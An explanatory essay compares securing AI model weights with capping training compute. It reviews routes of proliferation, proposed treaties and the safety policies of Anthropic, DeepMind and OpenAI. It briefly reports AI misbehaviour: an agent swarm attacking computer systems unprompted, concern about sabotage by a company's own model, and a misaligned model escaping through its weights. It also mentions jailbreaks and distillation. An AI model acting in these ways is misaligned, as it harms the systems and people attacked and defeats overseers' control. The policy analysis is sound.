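# Securing model weights instead of capping training compute in AI developers' safety plans

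## Copying a model and training one: two routes to frontier AI

Weight security and compute caps are two ways of keeping a dangerous AI capability from spreading to more people, companies and states. Weight security consists of measures to stop anyone from copying a trained model off its developer's machines, including protection of the computing clusters that train and run it. A compute cap forbids training a model with more than a set amount of computation. Some AI developers' safety plans rely on security, call for government help with it, and put no limit on training. Whether security can replace a cap depends on how a capability spreads from the actor that first built it to others, and theft is only one of the ways.

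### What there is to steal

Current AI models are neural networks, long sequences of multiplications and additions whose results depend on numbers called weights, or parameters. To train a model, a computer repeatedly feeds the network a piece of text, compares the network's prediction with what actually comes next, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Leading models have processed tens of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) in training runs of more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it a little further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

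Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOP for the amount of calculation in a training run and FLOP per second for the speed of a chip or cluster. The largest run in the public estimates of Epoch AI, a research institute, is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip usually used for comparison, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so that run would take about 16,000 of them a year at full speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability reached at the time, at five times a year, so the undisclosed runs of late 2026 are probably several times larger than Grok 4's.

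Converting FLOP into money takes one line. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves in practice, and 3,600 turns seconds into hours. They assume 15 to 35% utilisation for the main phase of training and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% and $2, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million and one the size of Grok 4's about $1.1 billion. Epoch AI's own cost estimates, which Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, has charted up to July 2026, spread the cost of hardware over the run instead of charging rent. They come out lower, in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most expensive run, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023.

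In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter. The file fits on a portable drive and takes about three and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit internet connection. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their largest models. Outsiders therefore don't know how big those files are, but a file ten times the size of Kimi K3's would still fit on one large hard disk.

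A thief can copy in an afternoon a model whose final training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The thief also benefits from the experiments, data generation and unreleased models that came before that run. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models. The gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of copying it is also widening, because training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year, by Epoch AI's figures, while the cost of copying a file hardly changes.

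A thief who copies a model still needs chips to run it. Running one copy takes a modest number. A version of the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as a compatible machine. Serving millions of users takes far more. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Someone who wants a model for one cyberattack or one weapons project does not need to operate at that scale.

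### Five ways a capability reaches a second actor

Here, the leader is the developer that first has a capability, and a follower is anyone else trying to obtain it. Lead time is how long after the leader the first follower obtains the capability. Non-proliferation means keeping the capability from reaching more actors. Lead time and non-proliferation both cover all five routes by which an actor can obtain the capability.

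Of the two routes, weight security exists to stop theft of the weights, whether by an intruder who breaks into the cluster or an employee who copies the file. The security needed depends on the attacker. RAND, an American research institute, grades defences from SL1 (enough against amateurs) to SL5 (enough against the top operations of the most capable states).

A follower can also copy a leader's training methods without copying its model. Developers keep many of their training techniques unpublished, but these algorithmic secrets get out through stolen code, staff who change jobs, and conversation. The follower still has to pay for a training run, but can skip much of the exploration that takes up most of the leader's research budget. Securing the cluster protects the code stored in it but not what researchers know, which is one reason *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*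 (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the security of algorithmic secrets as a separate measure from the security of weights.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which requires neither a break-in nor access to the weights. The follower sends questions through the interface that ordinary customers use and trains on the answers. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude in this way.

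Training a model independently is the expensive route, because the follower has to acquire chips, data and skilled people and repeat the leader's work. It may well rely on published research and on knowing that such a model is possible. Even perfect security at the leading developer would not stop a follower from taking this route.

The last route is publication, which security against theft does not prevent, because the owner chooses to release the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the model's licence lets users modify it and train it further. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's count, 45 were available only through their developers' interfaces, and unrestricted open weights were the next most common form of release.

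A compute cap affects these routes differently, and much depends on when it takes effect. If it constrains the leading developer before the dangerous model exists, and if the capability needs more compute than the cap allows, there is no dangerous model to steal, distil or publish. Barnett and colleagues similarly observe that authorities could prevent models from proliferating by preventing anyone from training them. If the leader's model already exists, a cap does far less, as the right-hand column shows.

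| Route | Does weight security block it? | Does a compute cap block it once the leader's model exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Yes, as far as the security holds | No |
| Theft or leakage of methods | Partly: it protects stored code, not what staff know | No, and better methods achieve more under the same cap |
| Distillation | No | Only if the follower's own training run exceeds the cap |
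| Independent training | No | Yes, for as long as the capability needs more compute than the cap allows |
| Publication of weights | No | No, though it can limit further training of the published model |

Weight security fully covers one of the five routes. That would be enough if the other four were slow, expensive or blocked by other means, and most of the dispute is about whether they are.

### What a compute cap is

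A compute cap forbids training above a set amount of compute, for one developer, one country or everyone. The scope matters as much as the limit, because a cap on American developers alone leaves everyone else free to pass them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

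A paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California contains the most fully drafted cap so far, written as a treaty between states. Article IV begins, "Each Party agrees to ban and prohibit AI training above the following thresholds": 10^24 FLOP for a training run and 10^23 FLOP for post-training, meaning further training of a model after its main run. Any training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training. The post-training limit is lower because many such models are already public. Nobody can recall their weights, but the drafters think states could still prevent large modifications to them.

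Anyone planning a training run between 10^22 FLOP and the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP must report it beforehand, hand over the code and data for inspection, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The treaty body could change these thresholds and grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

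The definitions close some loopholes. A "training run" covers every process that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Parties count operations either as performed or as their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever total is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to lower-precision arithmetic. Every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, so cheating on unmonitored hardware would be very slow.

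This cap is severe. By Denain and Wu's formula, with the same middling assumptions as before, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs a little over $2 million. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the cap allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, used three times the cap. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below DeepSeek-V3 to leave a margin for improvements in method that get more capability out of each operation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found four that name a prohibited level: 10^24 FLOP in the treaty just described, 10^25 in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, both of which would also require a licence from 10^25 upwards. Grok 4 would be legal with a licence under the two 10^27 limits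 and forbidden under the other two.

Some proposals limit hardware instead of operations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes a FLOP cap, which limits total operations, from a hardware cap, which limits the computing capacity an actor may own and use. In its example, a hardware cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second would allow five H100s. Below, "compute cap" means a limit on total training FLOP unless otherwise stated.

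Some existing rules attach duties to training above a certain amount of compute without capping it. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required reports to the government from developers above a set level of training compute and from cloud companies hosting clusters faster than 10^20 operations a second. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Governments have mostly taken the reported numbers on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which reviews the American, European and British approaches, finds that none includes an independent technical means of checking them. These thresholds are easily confused with caps because both can use the same figure. At 10^25 FLOP, one of the proposals above would ban training, two would start requiring licenses, and European law imposes paperwork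 and safety duties.

Chip export controls restrict who may buy advanced AI chips or the machines that make them, but they don't limit how large a model anyone may train. A company in the exporting country can train as large a model as it can afford, and a company in a restricted country may train as large a model as it can with the chips it has, rents abroad or smuggles in. Scher and colleagues' treaty caps training by its members and adds export controls on states that stay outside. Without a cap, export controls resemble weight security more than a cap, because both hold followers back while letting the leader continue. When they work, export controls make independent training harder, while weight security makes theft harder.

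### The substitution, strong and weak

Relying on weight security instead of a compute cap to prevent proliferation departs from most proposals for halts and caps. In the plans that Barnett and colleagues surveyed, states usually limit compute and also protect existing models, since a leaked model could make control impossible. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, comes closer to using security in place of a cap. As Barnett and colleagues summarise it, that plan combines weight security with export controls and the protection of algorithmic secrets to keep AI from rogue actors, and relies on threats of sabotage to restrain rival states.

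People who favour security without a cap may hold either of two positions. The strong position is that good enough security makes a cap unnecessary. Its supporters argue that if nobody can steal the leader's model, the capability will not spread, and limiting training would add a burden but no protection. The weak position is that security is what a developer can do while no cap exists. A company cannot impose a treaty on its competitors, but it can secure its own model weights, and it may do so while hoping or even campaigning for a cap.

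The strong form fails if any other route gives followers the capability soon after the leader has it, unless something besides security closes that route. The weak form holds even then, because a developer with no cap to rely on still has reason to prevent the quickest and cheapest kind of copying. It is in doubt only if the lead time gained from security is too short to justify the expense, or if the promise of security becomes an excuse to delay a cap that governments would otherwise have adopted.

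Both forms concern only the spread of a capability, but Scher and colleagues want their cap mainly because a developer could lose control of its own model. Securing the weights does not limit what the leading developer may train.

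## What developers' plans say about security and about limits on training

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a plan for handling dangerous capabilities in their models. All three companies write at length about security, but none sets a cap on training compute, either for itself or for the industry. None claims that securing model weights makes a cap unnecessary. Readers have to infer how security relates to compute limits from what each company promises, recommends and omits.

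### Two plans by individual researchers

Two earlier documents, both personal views, show more openly how security fits into a developer's whole strategy. In *The Checklist*, published in September 2024, Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman set out what Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, would have to get right for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well. He divided the work into three periods. In the first, the company prepares. In the second, its AI systems take over much of the safety research. In the third, AI is superhuman across the board, and Bowman expected governments to be making most of the important decisions.

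Bowman put staying close to the frontier, within the limits of Anthropic's safety policy, near the top of his list for the period of preparation. He reasoned that a company without big clusters and up-to-date methods would lose most of its chance to do useful safety work. Heavy security comes later, when AI is doing the research. He thought the weights would by then be among the most sought-after objects in the world, and the company would have to withstand top-priority attacks from the most capable states. He was prepared to cut machines off from outside networks, though this would make most researchers' work much harder. He wanted nearly as much protection for algorithmic secrets. He pointed out that the same barriers would help contain a misaligned model, which can't easily spread without access to its own weights.

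*The Checklist* has no item for a compute cap. It relies mainly on Anthropic's own safety policy to restrain development, and Bowman proposed a demanding test of whether that policy is well written. If another developer adopted it and put someone in charge who thought the dangers of advanced AI were mostly nonsense, outsiders should still expect that developer to behave safely. Bowman's plan therefore implies the substitution in its weak form. The developer keeps up with the frontier, secures what it builds, and uses a written policy to decide when to stop.

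Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied to Bowman that a developer needs SL5 once AI speeds up AI research more than fivefold. At five times the normal pace, a year of progress takes about ten weeks. Anyone who stole a model capable of this speed-up and had enough chips could use it to research and build the next one. A developer that accepted Greenblatt's condition but could not reach SL5 would have to limit its own development to stay below the fivefold speed-up.

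Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) sets out a plan for Magma, an imagined responsible AI developer. Magma scales up its models aggressively until AI begins to speed up AI research substantially. Meanwhile, it spends most of its safety effort on preparation, which includes warning others about the risks, getting ready to hand safety research to AI, and building extreme security. Magma aims either to develop AI that can safely take over from its human researchers or to help bring about a long, coordinated pause. If it can do neither, it gives up its place at the frontier. Magma secures its weights so that it can remain a leading developer until one of those two goals is within reach. Clymer does not offer security as a replacement for limits, since a coordinated pause would limit training for everyone.

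### Anthropic's promise to pause, and why it withdrew it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) began in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

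That was a limit on training, though it applied to only one company and depended on what a model could do, not on how much compute was used to train it. Anthropic used compute only to decide when to test. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that from October 2024 the company planned a full assessment each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, or after six months' worth of improvements made after training. An Anthropic staff member points out in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones.

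Anthropic had meanwhile narrowed some of its promises on security. In October 2024 it removed protection against distillation from the standard for its less capable models, because it judged that they could not yet do much harm. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that its ASL-3 safeguards had to stop. Anthropic reasoned in its changelog that the danger from biological and chemical weapons came from large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, which they were more likely to do with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) than by stealing the weights. With AI that could do AI research, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself. It therefore did not regard theft by its own staff as a major source of risk for the models of 2025.

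Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, of February 24, 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the higher levels alone. On this last point, Anthropic quoted RAND researchers, who had called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

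Anthropic bases these reasons on an argument about collective action in the policy's introduction. The danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. A promise to keep one's own models safe regardless of what others do could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

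The argument is stronger against pausing than against security. A developer that stops training gives its competitors time to overtake it, while one that secures its weights loses some speed and money but continues training and prevents competitors from getting a free copy of its work. Anthropic still applies the argument to both, and declines to promise the higher levels of security on its own. The argument does apply to security when two companies have equally dangerous models and only one protects its model, because a thief will go to the other and the careful company's spending will do little to stop the capability from spreading. This is a reason to want security requirements for the whole industry, but a weaker reason for any one company to go without them, especially one whose model is better than the rest.

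### What version 3 promises on security

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still current when the company updated its policy page on December 2. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. The policy gives advice on theft for three of its four capability thresholds.

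| Capability of the model | Security in Anthropic's own plan | Security Anthropic recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the existing ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Stands in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for a wider range of uses | Probably about SL4 |
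| Automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams, including AI research | "Moonshot R&D for security" | Probably about SL4 |

The gap between the columns is widest in the last row. Anthropic uses "moonshot R&D for security" to mean research projects on ambitious and perhaps unconventional ways to protect its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. It promises to fund and complete the projects, but not that they will succeed or that its weights will be at SL4 by a given date. The goals in its accompanying Frontier Safety Roadmap are public targets on which it will grade itself, and the company says they are "not hard commitments."

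SL4 is a puzzling choice for the last row. Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to argue strongly that nobody, including teams backed by top-tier states, would become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. In RAND's scheme, the level designed for such states' top operations is SL5. Greenblatt also asked for SL5, though at a higher degree of acceleration than the doubling Anthropic uses as its threshold. Either Anthropic thinks SL4 would be enough to make such an operation unlikely, or it doesn't expect developers to have to defend against the most capable states.

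A clause on governance makes the second reading possible. Anthropic writes that security should be able to stop the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime covering the whole industry. Actors who are bound by one "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights." If the United States and China both enforced the same safety rules on their developers, a Chinese company that stole an American model would have to guard it and restrict its use just as the American company had. The theft would be a commercial loss, but the model would not have reached anyone willing to run it without safeguards. Developers in both countries could design their defences to stop the remaining outsiders, such as a smaller state or a criminal group, and SL4 might be enough for that.

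The clause depends on the word "credible", because a state that joined such a regime would still want its rivals' best models, for military use among other things. It would also have good reason to hide a stolen copy from inspectors, so a developer that had relaxed its defences would learn of the theft too late. Still, Anthropic treats rules that bind everyone as reducing the need for security, which reverses the substitution's premise that security reduces the need for rules. But the regime Anthropic has in mind would not necessarily cap compute. It would enforce the recommendations, which ask developers to make a strong case that their systems are safe and place no limit on how large those systems may be.

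Anthropic thinks third parties with authority over all the leading developers should decide who has to make such a case and whether it is good enough, and that countries should harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. It also concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good safety argument. Bowman's test was meant to expose this weakness. A sceptic asked for a strong argument that a model is safe would quickly find one, but could still carry out a list of required controls more or less faithfully.

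### The promise to delay when in the lead

An appendix to the policy contains what remains of the commitment to pause. It applies to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument. The commitment lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

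Anthropic also makes a promise for the opposite case. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a good case for the model's safety, it will match or exceed their protections and delay until it has done so. Between these two cases, when competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless, Anthropic does not promise to delay. It says only that it would strongly consider pausing in circumstances the appendix does not cover. Commercial competition makes this middle case the most likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). With a gap that small, Anthropic would have trouble finding clear evidence that no competitor was about to catch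 up.

Weight security matters a great deal to the first promise, since a leader whose model is stolen loses its lead and with it the obligation to delay. Good security would preserve the conditions in which Anthropic has said it would hold back. Security and delay therefore support each other, because the developer protects its lead and then uses that lead to work on safety. In the strong form of the substitution, by contrast, a developer that has secured its weights has no further need to slow down.

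The policy as a whole implies the weak form. Anthropic describes what one company can do without rules for everyone, and hopes for such rules. It does not argue that a cap would be pointless if weights were secure. In the policy, it mostly asks governments for regulation, and government help in guarding the weights comes up only in the RAND quotation that accompanied version 3.0.

### The threshold for automated AI research

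Anthropic has since concluded that it has reached the last of its thresholds. Under the policy, it reaches this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the normal rate of progress, observed or expected, where AI's contribution to research plausibly accounts for much of the change and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

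In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a developer in a normal year uses three times as much compute as the year before and its methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of nine times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). This is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. In July the company added that a constant rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

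Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how Anthropic's account of whether it had met the threshold changed within a few weeks. The company first wrote, in an amended prospectus for its share offering, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, filed on November 10, it said it had done so, because of the models it expected to build and how fast its work was advancing overall, and not because of anything its current models had shown. In a document dated a day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

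METR, an outside evaluator with access to extensive private data, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Under the first version of the policy, a company that reached a new level without the matching safeguards would have had to pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's obligations at this threshold are to do the security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, assess its models' behaviour, better test its safeguards against misuse, and publish risk reports with an outside review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the testing goal on October 6, nearly three months early, with an automated system for finding jailbreaks. That system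 protects against misuse by people with ordinary access to the model. To protect the weights at this threshold, Anthropic recommends security of about SL4 for the whole industry, itself included, but does not promise to follow that recommendation on its own.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, has a similar structure. It lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous and recommends a RAND security level for each. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of AI researchers. Anthropic's highest recommendation is also SL4, for the same capability.

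DeepMind recommends these security levels to frontier developers in general, and its own adoption of them depends partly on whether others adopt them too. It says one developer's security is worth much less to society if the others don't match it. A thief can steal a comparable model from a less secure developer, which counts against the strong claim that security can replace a compute cap. If security works only when every developer with a comparable model has it, then it requires nearly as much coordination as a cap does, at least among the leading developers.

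The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical, and lists its own security controls instead of using RAND's scale. A model that reaches High in any of the tracked areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement) needs security controls to match. At Critical, OpenAI wants safeguards during development as well as before release. One sign that self-improvement has reached Critical is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Greenblatt wanted SL5 at the same fivefold speed-up.

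OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level, and wrote that until it had, it would halt further development of any model that reached that level. This commitment comes closer to a limit on training than anything in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, because it does not depend on who is in the lead. However, if another developer released a system with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements, provided that it said so publicly, judged that this would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and still kept its protections above the other developer's.

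Like the RSP, both frameworks imply the weak form of substituting security for a compute cap. DeepMind and OpenAI respond to rising capability with more security and other safeguards, and let each developer's budget determine how much compute it uses for training. Neither company argues that a cap would be useless. A halt like OpenAI's could prevent a capability from spreading if it came early enough, but it starts only after a model has shown the capability, when there are already weights to steal.

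### The turn towards limits in 2026

During 2026 the companies began to propose limits of their own, though none on compute. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals aimed mainly at the US federal government. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. As in the European Union's law, the compute figure determines who has duties, and covered developers could still train models of any size. Anthropic adds that the FLOP needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense.

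Anthropic's security proposals are broad but not very specific, and they do not name a RAND security level. Developers would have to run a security programme covering weights, the machines that train and run models, outside partners' access and internal development, with stronger protection where a breach would do more harm. They would hire testers to attack their defences, including those around algorithmic secrets, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness the testers found. They would have to report any theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it. Anthropic also wants channels through which developers can warn the agency and one another about distillation. The government would collect this information, pass on warnings and eventually support test attacks on developers' defences that its own agencies run or help to run.

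Anthropic also wants governments to be able to block or deter dangerous models. It suggests that an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy more models until it corrects its violations or, in extreme cases, restrict access to a model already in use. In an essay published alongside the framework, Amodei argued for mandatory testing and thought that even tougher regulation might become necessary, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The proposed powers concern deployment, so a model that the government kept off the market would still exist on its developer's servers, where only weight security would protect it from theft.

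By September Amodei had decided that the companies needed to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would let researchers greatly reduce the danger.

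Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law now makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Pacing, in this plan, means taking enough time over each model to align it and build its safeguards, and letting outsiders confirm the work. Amodei added that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

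*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published on November 30, explains why Amodei still rejects a pause. He considers a pause infeasible, and also undesirable because AI has great benefits, because he believes it can be built safely, and because authoritarian states must not build it first. He would combine a slower pace at home with American export controls on China. In a commentary, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) adds that Amodei also supports three bills in Congress to restrain China, including the Chip Security Act, and thinks the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

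Of all the companies' documents, Amodei's two essays come closest to openly substituting security for limits on training. He argues explicitly against stopping, and relies on measures that keep followers behind so that the leader can go more slowly. But he does not claim that these measures make limits unnecessary. The five principles he proposes for federal law include pacing the frontier and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

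The speed limit would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research inside the company. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Four months is much less than the year or two Amodei had hoped for. It is also less than the roughly six months that Scher and colleagues estimate the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States paused alone. If both figures are roughly right, American developers could observe a 60-day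 wait and stay ahead, as long as nobody stole the new model during that time.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the main phase of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to secure the weights and improve the models' alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

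A month before, Anthropic had seemed unwilling to go this far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's prospectus that, apart from the embedded evaluators, it would pace itself only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay was a modest exception, but it tied a limit on training to security, because the company held back a training run until it could better protect the result. A rule requiring every developer to reach a given security level before starting a large run would make such delays mandatory, limiting training until developers reached that level. None of the companies has proposed such a rule, although Amodei would have developers assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model.

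OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They say AI should give people more power over their lives and leave them in charge of the future, and they give this as the reason both for building it and for limiting it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI labs to agree on the limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

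Unlike a compute cap, a limit on capability does not weaken as training methods improve, but it is much harder to apply in advance. Inspectors can estimate the FLOP of a planned run from the number of chips and how long they will run, but they can't learn what a model can do until someone has trained it, at least in part, and tested it. A developer that finds its model exceeds the limit already has the weights and must keep them from everyone else. OpenAI's limit would also apply only to superintelligence, and Altman and Brockman consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so for now each company could still train with as much compute as it can afford.

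## The argument for securing weights instead of capping compute

The parts of the argument for the substitution are scattered across developers' plans and essays on AI security. Put together in its strongest version, it has five premises:

1. Theft is the fastest way for anyone else to get a frontier model.
2. Developers can secure their weights in time, with government help.
3. Few others could soon train an equal model.
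4. The knowledge needed to train one reaches them slowly.
5. The leader uses its lead time well, and its own model is not the main danger.

If all five are true, a dangerous capability stays with a careful developer long enough for the rest of the world to prepare for it, and a compute cap is unnecessary.

### The case for each premise

The first premise is easiest to defend for a model that its developer has not released. Nobody can download or distil a model without some access to it, so a follower has to steal it or train its own. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, treats the theft of internal models as the real risk to American interests. RAND calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because they contain the results of its spending on data, algorithms and compute. So far, though, followers seem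 to have come close to the frontier by other means. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, says Chinese developers have kept up through talent, smuggled or rented American chips, and distillation, and does not include stolen weights in its explanation.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, makes the most optimistic case for the second premise in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He points out that weights are very large files that almost nobody needs to handle directly, including most of the developer's own researchers. Engineers could therefore build a data centre that lets questions in and answers out but restricts what kind of data can leave and how fast. He compares weights to the private keys behind secure internet connections, which their owners manage to protect although billions of people depend on them every day. He is less sure that weights will be secured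 in time, and admits that work on secure AI is not keeping pace with AI itself. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Clymer expects that governments might not be willing to require strong security until less than two years before AI becomes extremely dangerous.

The main support for the third premise is the cost of compute. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have the people, energy and data to compete but not the chips or the money. It estimates that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both chip smuggling and distillation. Even if there are few capable followers, each must also guard its weights and not publish them, because a single equally capable model on a public website would end everyone's lead.

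The fourth premise is the weakest. Developers publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. However, methods are much harder to secure than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that someone can pass on a few of them in a short conversation. Even Brundage suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, but he replies that they are valuable only to someone with the chips to use them. If he is right, the argument can hold even if many secrets leak, as long as followers remain short of compute.

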